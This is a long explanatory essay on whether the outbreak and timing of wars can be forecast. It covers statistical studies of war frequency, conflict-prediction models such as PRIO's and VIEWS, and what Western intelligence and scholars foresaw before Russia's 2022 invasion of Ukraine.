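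Clauset called it a "profound mystery" that the rate of war appeared constant while the number of states, their populations and their weapons all changed enormously. One explanation he offered is that changes in different regions cancelled out. Wars became rarer among European powers after 1945 but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the constant world rate was a coincidence, and a forecaster who assumed a constant rate in each region would have been badly wrong about these regions.

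Other researchers have found changes in the rate at which wars start. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used Project Mars, a database of conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars started far less often after 1950. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found almost the opposite for conflicts in general. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he wrote that, apart from two jumps during the world wars, the typical rate at which conflicts start quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because minor clashes could have become more common while conventional wars became rarer. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes in the number of people killed in wars around the 1830s, 1910,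 1950 and 1994, though this concerns the size of wars rather than their dates.

The rate at which wars break out seems to be roughly constant over a few years but not over generations. A forecaster can therefore use the average of recent decades for next year with little loss of accuracy, but should not expect that average to hold in fifty years.

### One pair of states at a time

World totals combine the wars of many states. Someone who wants to know whether India and Pakistan will fight next year needs to know whether the dates of conflicts between those two countries look random.

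Davis, Duncan and Siverson (1978), in *The Dynamics of Warfare*, argued that the pattern of wars is clearest if researchers divide the wars into dyads, or pairs of states. They found that wars from 1816 to 1965 did not start independently of one another, and that one war seemed to make others more likely for a while. The method creates part of this clustering because, as in Wallace's study of arms races, it counts each world war as many wars that start close together. But the clustering is also real in a sense, since many of the states fought because their allies were fighting.

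Another approach is to measure how long each pair of states stays at peace between conflicts. The Correlates of War record of militarised disputes contains 2,369 such gaps from 1816 to 2014. Their lengths follow a power law quite well between about eight months and 55 years. The number of gaps of length t is roughly proportional to t^(−1.3), so a one-year gap is about 20 times as common as a ten-year gap.

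Under the power law, the hazard rate is highest soon after a conflict and then falls, whereas in a Poisson process it is constant.

| Years of peace since the last dispute | Chance of a new dispute in the next year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 7% |

The percentages are too high to use as forecasts because a gap can be measured only when a pair clashes again, so pairs that never had another dispute are left out.

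The risk could also appear to fall because the data combine pairs that differ in how often they clash. Suppose that half the gaps between disputes come from pairs that clash every two years on average and half from pairs that clash every twenty, and that the risk for each pair never changes. Just after a dispute, the average chance of another within a year is 22%. After ten years of peace it is only 5%, because nearly all the pairs still at peace are the ones that clash less often.

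To find out whether the risk really falls over time, researchers have to look at each pair separately, and few pairs have clashed often enough for that. Seven have at least twenty gaps between clashes: China and Russia, China and the United States, Russia and the United States, France and Germany, India and Pakistan, Iran and Iraq, and Israel and Syria. A power law is a plausible fit for all seven. A constant risk is implausible for Iran and Iraq and for the two pairs that include the United States, but it can't be ruled out for the other four. The risk probably falls with time for at least some rivals.

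Even if it does, the timing is far from regular. Among these seven pairs, a short gap was not reliably followed by either another short one or a long one. The date of the last dispute would help a forecaster estimate the current danger, but the length of the peace before it would add little.

These results are also about militarised disputes rather than wars. No two states have fought enough wars with each other for a similar test.

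Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, studied violence inside countries using the same ratio of variance to average as Richardson. They counted internal wars in China, deadly riots in the United States, and disturbances in eleven European series that stretch back to ancient Greece, all in five-year periods. The ratio was 8.56 for China and 19.34 for the United States, so the events were heavily clustered. For the European series it was between 0.89 and 1.35, close to what a Poisson process would give.

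The ratio is much less sensitive when events are rare, and the European lists have fewer events than the Chinese ones, so the results don't show that unrest was random in Europe but not in China. Suppose the underlying rate of violence typically varies by half its average in every country. With an average of 20 events per period, the ratio will be about 6. With an average of one event every two periods, it will be about 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Jochim and Bornholdt describe the European data as too sparse for some of their other comparisons.

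### Why the world total looks random anyway

Researchers have measured the time between one dispute and the next anywhere in the world, regardless of which states were involved. In each of five eras since 1816, these gaps fit a constant rate better than a power law. Disputes can therefore look clustered when sorted by pair of states but random when all pairs are combined.

The explanation is the Palm–Khintchine theorem, a result in probability. If many independent sequences of events run at the same time, and each contributes only a small share of the total, the combined sequence will be close to a Poisson process, even if the events in each sequence are quite regular. Engineers have long applied the theorem to telephone exchanges. A person may ring her mother at six every Sunday, but the calls arriving from thousands of subscribers look random. *Poisson process approximation for dependent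 superposition of point processes* (2009) bounds the error in this approximation.

To see how it could apply to war, imagine 100 pairs of states, each of which goes to war exactly once every 200 years. The pairs' cycles started at different times, so their wars fall in unrelated years. On average, one war breaks out somewhere every two years.

| Outbreaks in a year | Share of years with 100 clockwork pairs | Share of years in a Poisson process |
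|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Richardson's yearly test could not tell these apart, even though anyone who knew when a pair last fought could predict the year of its next war two centuries in advance.

The date of the latest war in the world doesn't help predict the date of the next, because the next war nearly always involves a different pair of countries. Each pair fights on its own strict timetable, but the timetables are unrelated.

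The example doesn't depend on why the pairs fight. Wars caused by visible shifts in power would give much the same yearly totals as wars caused by leaders' secret decisions, so the good fit of Richardson's table is almost no evidence for or against Gartzke's argument.

One limit of the theorem is that the sequences must be independent. In 1914 and 1939, many states went to war because others had. Counting each world war as a single event, as Clauset did, removes most of this dependence from the data, but counting every pair of enemies separately leaves it in.

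The theorem also works best over periods short compared with the gaps between a pair's wars. Over longer periods, the pattern within each pair starts to show. In the clockwork example, the number of wars in 50 years would be too steady to look random, with a variance only three-quarters of the average. Richardson found the opposite over 54 years, with a variance more than three times the average.

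Richardson's result could mean that some generations were more warlike everywhere, perhaps because of a change in technology or in the balance between the great powers, or that single quarrels led to several wars. If quarrels began at random and each typically led to three or four wars within a generation before dying down, the variance over 54 years would be three or four times the average, even if no quarrel affected any other. The yearly table would still look random, because few single years would contain two wars from the same quarrel. The world totals alone can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for forecasting. Under the first explanation, a war between two states would be a reason to worry about others, while under the second it would be a reason to worry mainly about those two.

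### From the world to a single pair

World totals are still useful for some predictions. At Clauset's average of one new war between states every 1.91 years, the chance of at least one in the next year is about 41%, and in the next five years it is about 93%. If his model is right, these chances stay the same however long it has been since the last war.

The yearly total gives almost no information about who will fight. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of states could go to war. If all of them were equally likely to fight, each would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of starting a war in a given year, and nobody could tell which ones would. But ten pairs with a 5% chance each, and 990 with almost none, would produce nearly the same number of wars. A forecaster who could identify those ten would know where most of the world's wars would start, although the yearly totals would look just as random.

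The totals can't show how predictable the wars of those ten pairs are, either. Each pair might face a constant 5% risk each year, or it might have a war every twenty years on a date that a well-informed observer could work out. Richardson made a similar point about marriage. The number of weddings follows statistical laws, but a biographer can still explain how a particular couple came to marry.

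## What statistical models can and cannot forecast

Yearly totals can't show which countries will have the next war. Researchers use statistical models to forecast this, mainly for conflicts within countries, which are far more common than wars between states. They usually test a model with an *out-of-sample forecast*, a prediction checked against data they did not use to build the model. The strictest test is to publish forecasts and wait, since nobody can adjust a model to fit events that haven't happened yet.

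### Nine years of published forecasts

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published yearly forecasts of the probability of armed conflict in every country until 2050. Two of them and a colleague later compared the forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018.

*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) describes a model that used poverty, education, population, ethnic composition, and past conflicts in each country and its neighbours. Its developers used historical data to estimate how likely a country at peace was to go to war and how likely a country at war was to remain at war. They combined these estimates with projections of the background factors to produce a probability of war for each future year.

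Counting hits and misses required choosing how high a probability had to be to count as predicting war. The table compares the results with those of the original tests. PRIO's project description, *Conflict Prediction*, gives those original results for forecasts seven to nine years ahead. False alarms are shown as a share of the cases in which there was no war.

| Probability that counts as predicting war | Wars caught in the original tests | False alarms in the original tests | Wars caught, 2010–2018 | False alarms, 2010–2018 |
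|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 63% | 3.0% | 30% | 0.6% |
| At least 30% | 79% | 8.5% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

The forecasts caught fewer wars than expected from the tests, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The real results with a 30% threshold are close to the test results with a 50% one. This suggests that the model still distinguished dangerous countries from safe ones about as well, but that its probabilities were too low. That would happen if the decade was more violent than the background factors implied. The comparison makes the model look slightly better than it was, because the real results include the first few years, which should have been easier to forecast.

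The forecasts correctly pointed to a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and to the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka. They missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011, and the model had no variable for political upheavals like the Arab Spring. Nygård and colleagues conclude that the model can often predict that a war will occur, but not when. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk 2021), a longer evaluation, adds that the model did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones and missed some broad regional shifts.

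Catching nearly 70% of wars is less impressive if most of them had already started. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 country-years have a war, and that 130 of those wars continued from the year before. A model could catch 105 of the 150, or 70%, without predicting a single new war. The Burkina Faso forecast shows that the real model predicted at least one new war, but we can't tell from the overall figure how many it predicted.

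### VIEWS and the wars that continue

Hegre now leads VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which PRIO runs with Uppsala University. It issues monthly forecasts for up to three years ahead. According to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023.

Much of this success comes from predicting that fighting will continue where it is already happening. The system's list for 2026 ranks Ukraine first, followed by Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso, all of which already had fighting in 2025. Copying out the previous year's ten deadliest countries would also have got many right, and seven out of ten is hard to judge without knowing how many.

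VIEWS is less reliable at forecasting how deadly a continuing war will be. It forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, although UCDP had already recorded 59,600 for 2025 when the forecast came out. The forecast is an average over many possible futures, including some in which the war ends early, so it doesn't mean that the war was likely to become half as deadly. If 56,000 deaths and almost none were equally likely, the average would be 28,000, which is far from both outcomes.

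Hegre et al. (2020) checked the forecasts VIEWS published for Africa from July 2018 to December 2019 and found that the forecasts did well compared with earlier tests on 2015 to 2017. For the next three years, they forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and saw some signs of lower risk in Cameroon and Mozambique. In August 2020, insurgents in northern Mozambique captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia, and the war there got much worse. A government would most want advance warning of this kind of change, though one such case doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong.

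To see whether anyone could predict such changes, VIEWS held a competition. Contestants had to forecast how much monthly deaths would rise or fall, so they got no credit for knowing that a war would continue at the same level. They submitted their forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 by September 2020, for countries and for small squares of territory in Africa.

*The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports that models predicted changes better than a baseline. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), which all three also co-wrote, states that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Both can be true if a few strong entries beat the baseline and the rest did not.

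A forecast of no change is hard to beat partly because most places are peaceful. About 87% of country-months have no deaths from armed conflict, as do about 99% of observations for the small squares. When deaths stay at zero, a forecast of no change is exactly right. A model that predicts a small increase is slightly wrong, and these errors add up over thousands of peaceful cases.

Vesco and colleagues also combined all the entries into one forecast and found that it was significantly better than the average entry. This is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because the squared error of a simple average of forecasts can never be larger than the contestants' average squared error. Suppose one contestant forecasts 10 more deaths, another forecasts 30 more, and the true increase is 25. Their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. The average of their forecasts is 20, which has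 a squared error of only 25. The improvement of 100 comes entirely from the gap between the two forecasts and would be the same whatever the true number was. Combining forecasts is still a good idea, but a harder test is whether the combination beats the best simple rule.

### Onsets in countries long at peace

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) left out every month of continuing conflict and tried to predict only the months in which violence began. They counted as an onset any month with at least one death from organised violence, including terrorist attacks, after a month with none. This threshold is much lower than UCDP's 25 deaths in a year.

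Most onsets follow recent violence. In the month after a conflict stops, the chance that it starts again is close to 40%, and almost 90% of the 2,112 onsets came within two years of the last conflict. Once a country has been at peace for ten years, the risk is only about 0.2% a month, or 2.4% a year. Mueller and Rauh call predicting onsets after long peace the *hard problem*. It matters because a country that has one outbreak is likely to have more.

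The researchers added information from more than four million news articles, which came from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two services that gather reports from around the world. A program sorted the vocabulary into 30 topics by finding words that tend to appear together, such as "export", "tariff" and "agreement". The researchers then measured what share of each country's coverage went to each topic every month.

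They turned this into a forecast with a random forest, which averages the results of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the cases by yes-or-no conditions. In one simplified tree, countries with little recent coverage of international relations had a 4.1% chance of an onset in the next month, against 1.9% for the others. The full trees tend to split first by how recently a country had a conflict, then by news topics. The same change in the news can therefore shift the forecast much more for a peaceful country than for one that has just stopped fighting.

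Mueller and Rauh tested their model under the conditions a real forecaster would face. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they trained it only on earlier news and conflicts, then made a forecast.

| Information used | AUC for all onsets | AUC for onsets after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past conflict only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Forecasts based only on past conflict looked excellent across all cases, but were no better than guessing for countries that had long been at peace. The model that used news did much better on these hard cases. There were few of them, so the margin of error is wide, but even the bottom of the news model's range, 0.72, is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

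Much of the useful information came from news topics unrelated to violence. Before a hard onset, newspapers wrote less about the economy, trade and transport than in peaceful months, and almost twice as much about terrorism. Standard measures, such as child mortality and political institutions, did not reliably improve the forecasts once the model had the news and the conflict record. Neither did the prices of 60 commodities, although economists have found that price changes affect conflict.

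An AUC of 0.79 still allows many false alarms when onsets are this rare. An earlier version of *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2019) measured how many warnings issued a year ahead were correct. At settings that caught between 10 and 50% of all onsets, at least half of the model's warnings were correct. For countries long at peace, only 10 to 20% were correct, or four to nine false alarms for each correct warning. That may be accurate enough for a cheap precaution, such as sending a mediator, but not for an expensive one.

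The comparison between 0.53 and 0.79 also exaggerates how well the news predicts *when* a conflict will start. The conflict-only model used only how long a country had been at peace, so it could not distinguish Switzerland from a poor dictatorship that had also gone ten years without a death. News coverage makes them easy to tell apart, and a model that always ranked the dictatorship as more dangerous would get a decent AUC without predicting when a conflict would start. The news seems to contain some information about timing, because many of the shifts in coverage before an onset remain when Mueller and Rauh compare each country only with itself.

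The forecasts were nearly as good a year ahead as a month ahead. For the hard cases, the AUC was 0.79 for an onset in the next month and 0.73 for one in the next year. The small difference suggests that the model mostly detects tension that builds up slowly. If newspapers were reporting final preparations for violence, such as the movement of fighters, the model should do much better just before an outbreak.

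Mueller and Rauh have since turned the method into a public forecasting service. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 squares of territory.

*Predicting armed conflict using protest data* reports that adding protests substantially improved forecasts of new conflicts within African countries, compared with models that used only past conflict. Many armed uprisings begin as unarmed ones, as in Syria, so it makes sense that protests would give some warning. But most protests don't lead to armed conflict, so the researchers needed theories about when protests turn violent, for example because of how the government responds to them.

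### Rich data on Colombia and Indonesia

Forecasts for whole countries may fail because national figures hide what is happening locally. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) chose Colombia and Indonesia because these countries had the best local data they could find in the developing world.

One group of researchers tried to predict local violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia. In Colombia, they tried to predict clashes and attacks in 1,023 municipalities during the civil war, using reports from newspapers and a network of Catholic priests. In Indonesia, they tried to predict ethnic, religious, electoral and other group violence in subdistricts with about 22,000 people each. They had more than 350 variables for each place in Colombia and more than 400 in Indonesia, including terrain, roads, religion, rainfall, crop prices, drug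 production and election results. They tested the forecasts on the years 1998 to 2005 in Colombia and 2008 to 2014 in Indonesia, and trained the models for each forecast only on earlier years.

The models were very good at finding hot spots, defined as places with at least five violent incidents in a year, with an AUC of 0.916 in Colombia and 0.935 in Indonesia. But nearly all of this accuracy came from identifying which places were usually violent. Models using only features that stayed the same throughout the study, such as how rugged the land was, still reached 0.875 in Colombia and 0.920 in Indonesia.

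The researchers also tried to predict escalations, or unusually large rises in violence from one year to the next. These occurred in 4.5% of the test cases in Colombia and 3.3% in Indonesia. When the researchers set the models to get the most cases right overall, the models caught only about 5% of escalations in each country, despite respectable AUCs of about 0.80 in Colombia and 0.84 in Indonesia.

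That 5% depends on how willing the forecaster is to raise false alarms. Out of 1,000 Indonesian cases, about 33 would be escalations.

| How the researchers set the warning threshold | Escalations caught, out of 33 | False alarms, out of 967 calm cases |
|---|---|---|
| To get the most cases right | 1 or 2 | About 3 |
| To catch the most escalations while getting at least half of all cases right | About 32 | About 656 |

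A government using the strict threshold would miss nearly every escalation, while one using the loose threshold would have to send help to more than two-thirds of the country. Thresholds in between are possible, but Blattman and colleagues concluded that even these unusually good data could not support a workable early-warning system.

In a study of Indonesia and Colombia, the clearest test of timing removed the differences between places by subtracting each place's average number of incidents in earlier years from its number in a given year. A model could then succeed only by predicting when a place would be more or less violent than usual. The models explained about 1% of this variation in Indonesia. In Colombia they did slightly worse than a forecast that used none of the data.

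Weather, natural disasters and commodity prices seldom improved the forecasts and sometimes made them worse, even though they change from year to year and so should have been the most useful variables for predicting timing. Other studies have found that such shocks affect violence, but a real effect can be too small to be much use for forecasting. If a fall in coffee prices raises the chance of an attack from 4% to 5%, a researcher with enough data can detect the effect, but it would hardly help anyone predict which town will be attacked.

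The shocks were more useful when the researchers trained the models on half of the places, using all the years, and made predictions for the other half in those same years. Adding disasters, weather and prices then sometimes improved the results substantially. One possible reason is that the training data now included the effects of an unusual drought or price collapse, whereas data from earlier years alone may not have included a similar event. If so, forecasts should improve as the records get longer, but only slowly, because the records grow in real time.

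### Whether complex models beat the record of past violence

A forecaster might do as well by ignoring background variables and extending the recent record, which is roughly what Thomas Chadefaux and Thomas Schincariol recommended in November 2025. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* reports that autoregressive models did as well as or better than more complex ones in several countries, and that adding slow-changing background conditions often helped little or made the forecasts worse. Its explanation is that violence results mostly from earlier violence. One attack leads to revenge or a crackdown, both sides adapt, and fighting comes in bursts that have little to do with a country's income or terrain.

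A few months later, Mittermaier and colleagues reported that complex models did better than forecasts based only on past violence. Their models combine many decision trees and use data on past conflict, geography, natural resources, population, climate and some economic conditions. The researchers had entered the work in a second VIEWS competition, which ran in 2023 and 2024 and drew 24 entries from 13 teams.

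Entrants in that competition had to give a probability for each possible death toll instead of forecasting a single number. A single average can hide the most serious danger, a small chance of many deaths. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths has the same average, 1.2 deaths, as a 60% chance of two deaths.

The organisers scored these forecasts mainly with a measure that works like an average error, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives only one number, the score is the gap between that number and the true death toll. The table shows the scores for squares of territory in Africa and the Middle East, in deaths per square per month. Each forecast covered a calendar year and used data up to the previous October.

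| Year | Tree-based model | Best benchmark based on past violence | Forecasting no deaths anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 0.224 |

The tree-based model scored best every year, by about 10% in 2018 and by less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that such gaps understate the differences in forecast quality, because nearly all the squares have no deaths and every sensible forecast gets those right. They tested this with simulated data and found that small differences in the score probably reflect sizable differences in quality.

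The forecasts for 2021 and 2022 still failed badly. The score for forecasting no deaths is the average number of deaths per square per month, so the table implies about 21,000 deaths across the region in 2020 and 148,000 in 2021. Most of the increase came from the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which began in the first week of November 2020, just after the data for the 2021 forecasts ended. The tree-based model's score for 2021 was less than 2% better than the score for forecasting no deaths. The forecasts for 2022 could use data from nearly a year of the war but did hardly any better, so the deadliest phases of a known war were also hard to predict.

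In the final stage of the competition, the teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast July 2024 to June 2025. VIEWS ranked the tree-based entry first among the forecasts for squares of territory, according to Mittermaier and colleagues. This result is better evidence than those for earlier years because nobody knew the outcomes when the teams submitted their forecasts. But it covers only one year, and the organisers had warned that scores vary a lot from year to year.

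These results conflict less with Chadefaux and Schincariol's than they appear to. The benchmarks based on past violence were very basic. One, for example, treated the death tolls of the last twelve months as twelve equally likely forecasts for every month of the coming year. With an autoregressive model, by contrast, researchers estimate from the data how quickly violence tends to fade or spread. A complex model that beats the basic benchmarks might not beat a good autoregressive model.

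The tree-based models also relied on past violence. They differed from the benchmarks both in how they used it and in what other data they used, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the improvement. One hint that the method mattered is that a plain logit given the same task did two to three times worse at predicting which squares would have any deaths.

A newer model, presented in *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol 2026), supports the same conclusion. It uses only past deaths, but more flexibly. It takes the pattern of violence in an area over the last year, finds patterns with a similar shape in the historical record, even if they were larger or unfolded more slowly, and bases its forecast on what happened next in those cases. Schincariol reports that it was significantly more accurate than VIEWS, which combines many methods and uses a large number of background variables.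 On the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares. Schincariol's model forecast this for eight squares, and it happened in seven.

The most successful recent models for small areas get most of their predictive power from past violence, and the remaining disagreement is about how best to use it. These models help little with the harder problem of predicting war in a country that has been at peace for ten years. Such a country has no recent pattern of violence to match, and the pattern-matching program starts by looking for places with deaths in the past twelve months.

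### What the misses could mean

The models miss many new outbreaks and most changes in timing. This could be because researchers lack the right data, because the causes of conflict change over time, or because outsiders cannot learn the deciding facts. Each explanation implies a different expectation about how forecasts should improve.

If missing data are what limits forecasts, adding a new kind of information should improve them, and the improvement should last in tests on later years. Adding more data of the same kind should help much less. The news and protest results fit this well. Hundreds of local variables could not predict timing in Colombia, but they included no direct measure of, for example, trust between communities. Blattman and colleagues think trust might have helped if anyone could measure it.

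Past violence may also be a proxy for causes that nobody has measured. A town that had an attack last month probably has armed groups, grievances and weak policing, whether or not these appear in any dataset. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest this is one reason the conflict record is so useful. If they are right, better data on those causes should reduce the advantage of past violence as a predictor, and should help most where there hasn't been any violence yet.

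If the causes of conflict changed over time, a model would work well for a while and then get worse as the world moved away from the years it was trained on. In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Drew Bowlsby and colleagues found this pattern in a well-known model of political instability that Jack Goldstone and others had published in 2010. The model was very accurate in its original tests on 1995 to 2004, but those were its best years, and it did relatively badly afterwards. The Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with other models, including the one behind PRIO's forecasts to 2050.

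This fits the nine-year check, in which the model still ranked countries fairly well but gave probabilities that were too low. It also suggests retraining models often, as Mueller and Rauh do every month. If changing causes were the main problem, frequent retraining should remove most of it, except just after a sudden change.

Researchers could test for changing causes more directly by withholding some years from the middle of a long record and comparing the model's accuracy on those years and on the years after the record ends. If causes change over time, the model should do well on the withheld years, because it was trained on the years on both sides, and worse on the later ones. If the timing of outbreaks depends on facts that no dataset contains, it should do about equally badly on both. The Colombian and Indonesian tests came close to this when they made predictions for new places in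 years already covered by the training data. Shocks became more useful for prediction, which is consistent with changing causes but also with a record too short to include many droughts and price collapses.

The third explanation, a true limit, is difficult to establish because it implies that nothing will work. The best evidence would be a plateau, and Chadefaux's 2017 test was whether forecasts stall while the data keep improving. To be convincing, a plateau would have to appear in forecasts of *when* new conflicts start, since an overall score can keep rising as models get better at following wars already under way. It would also have to appear across teams using different methods and sources. If a news model, a protest model and a model built on satellite images all stopped improving at about the same level, and combining them didn't help, it would be hard to attribute the plateau to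 any one dataset.

Forecasts for countries long at peace have not reached a plateau. Adding news text raised the AUC for these countries from about 0.5, which is chance level, to about 0.8, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to a lack of data. Forecasts of the timing of changes within a particular place seem closer to a plateau. In Colombia and Indonesia, simple and sophisticated methods did about equally well, and accuracy did not clearly improve with more years of training data. But those forecasts were for whole years, and the data ended in 2005 and 2014. Daily data from mobile phones or social media might still help.

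A plateau in forecast accuracy could also arise because people act on forecasts. If a government sends soldiers to a district it sees is dangerous, the district may stay quiet because of them, and a score based on outcomes would count the warning as a false alarm even though it was right and useful. An armed group may also attack somewhere else because nobody expects it there. Blattman and colleagues mention both possibilities. Researchers could allow for this by recording where governments had sent troops or mediators, or by testing forecasts that nobody in power had seen.

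If these models stopped improving, that would also show a limit only for people who rely on the same kinds of public data. A news article might report that two sides are getting angrier, but it will rarely report that one of them has chosen a date to attack.

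## Whether people who knew more foresaw the date

If wars look random only because leaders hide their intentions, anyone who learns those intentions should forecast much better than everyone else, especially just before the fighting starts. Spies, allied governments and a few gamblers have had this knowledge.

### What Washington and London knew about Ukraine

Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders to reconstruct what American and British intelligence agencies had learned before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

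| When | What American and British officials had learned |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, and Putin might use a speech on 21 April to justify military action |
| October 2021 | A second build-up was under way, and Russia now seemed to want Kyiv |
| Mid-November 2021 | Russia needed only about two more months to be ready |
| December 2021 | The likely shape of the war plan, but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to use it |
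| Early January 2022 | Troops would attack from several directions, including Belarus, and land at an airport outside Kyiv |

Putin hid the plan from most of his inner circle, but the agencies probably didn't need a spy close to him to discover it. Commercial satellites photographed part of the build-up. Intercepted military messages described some actions that made little sense without an invasion, though they never mentioned one. One American official said most people in Russia didn't know about the plan, but it required so much preparation that "it was very difficult to hide".

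The forecasts became narrower as the date approached. The November estimate implied an invasion in mid-January at the earliest. On 11 February, according to press reports at the time, American officials told allies that Russia might attack on the 16th, which was eight days too early. On 18 February President Biden said publicly that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade and that he expected the attack within days. The invasion began six days later. Someone who was certain that Russia would invade within a year, but had no idea when, would have given that week about a 2% chance.

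This is good evidence that the timing of a war can be random to outsiders and fairly predictable to someone with better information. Some of it is weaker because it relies on people's memories of having been right. General Paul Nakasone, who ran the US National Security Agency, says in the oral history *‘Something Was Badly Wrong’* that he was convinced by 11 October. But the allies whom officials briefed in November can confirm what they were told, and most of them didn't believe it at the time.

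The same agencies had also warned of an invasion in April 2021, but none followed that spring. Biden telephoned Putin and offered him a summit, Putin gave a milder speech than expected, and the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. The warning may have been wrong, or the call may have delayed the war. CIA analysts who later reviewed the evidence thought Putin had most likely decided to invade in the first half of 2020. If so, the agencies were right about his intentions in April 2021 but ten months too early on the date.

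### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

In November 2021 Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, presented the American assessment to her NATO counterparts in Brussels. Only the British and the Baltic states fully accepted it, according to an account quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022). Agencies in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv thought Russia was bluffing to pressure Ukraine. France's ambassador to Ukraine said the French had the same information about the troops but "differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head".

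A British defence intelligence official thought the disagreement arose because the French and Germans started by asking "Why would he?" and the British by asking "Why wouldn't he?" A starting point can easily matter more than the evidence. Suppose that a build-up like Russia's is eight times as likely if a country means to invade as if it is bluffing. After seeing the same photographs of the build-up, an analyst who at first gave an invasion a 2% chance should raise that to 14%, and one who began at 30% should raise it to 77%.

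Allies also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The Americans often had to conceal the sources of their most sensitive information, so they were again asking allies to trust them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, doubted that more evidence would have helped, because the allies were convinced that an invasion made no sense.

They had good reasons to think so. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. Even that was about four million people, and European analysts thought the force at the border was much too small to deal with them. Poland's intelligence service could see that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits, short of fuel and ammunition. A sensible leader would not have tried to occupy Ukraine with such an army.

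The Europeans were right about the army but didn't realize that Putin had a much rosier view of it. The Americans expected Russia to take over quickly, so the plan looked more sensible to them than it was. This mistake may have helped them predict the invasion, because Putin was making it too. A forecaster needed to know what Putin believed, and someone who understood Ukraine better could easily make a worse forecast.

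The disagreement lasted almost until the invasion. According to Nasha Niva, President Macron and Chancellor Scholz still thought in February that they could dissuade Putin, and each went to Moscow that month to try.

### What scholars and the public expected

Most people who study international relations had only public information. Peterson, Tierney and Powers (2022) asked scholars at American universities whether Russia would use military force within a year against Ukrainian forces, or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Common Dreams (2023) reports that 362 experts answered the poll between 16 December 2021 and 27 January 2022. About 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know, according to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*.

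These figures are shares of scholars, not probabilities. If every scholar had put the chance at 51%, all of them might have said yes. Scholars could also say yes without expecting a full invasion, since a skirmish in the Donbas would have counted.

Scholars don't seem to have foreseen the invasion much better than the public did. *Daily Survey* (2022), a poll of 1,000 American adults on 24 to 26 January, found that 35% thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine within two years very likely and another 27% fairly likely. This poll asked about a longer period than the scholars' poll, which makes a yes easier to give, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

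By then the American and British governments had published much of their intelligence, and anyone who read a newspaper could adopt their forecast. Scholars had no such help in 2014, before Russia seized Crimea. Good Authority reports that 14% of 905 scholars expected Russian forces to intervene in Ukraine, in a poll that closed the night before those forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol. The difference between 14% and 56% may therefore be due more to what governments published than to what scholars had learned about Russia. The 2014 operation was also much smaller, so there was less to notice in advance.

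### Plans without decisions

A spy can't report a decision that nobody has made yet. Suppose a leader intends to decide on 1 February, and everything in his head in December makes an attack 70% likely. A spy who reads his diary in December should forecast 70%, and the leader himself couldn't make a better forecast.

This may have been the situation in December 2021, when the Americans and British understood the plan fairly well but had no proof that Putin had chosen to carry it out. If he had decided in 2020, nobody could confirm it for well over a year. If he kept his options open until February 2022, there was no earlier decision to confirm, and the best possible forecast was that war was likely but not certain. The CIA never established which was true. Its analysts guessed that he decided in early 2020, but they relied on hindsight, because events such as a change to the Russian constitution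 looked like preparations for war only after the war had begun.

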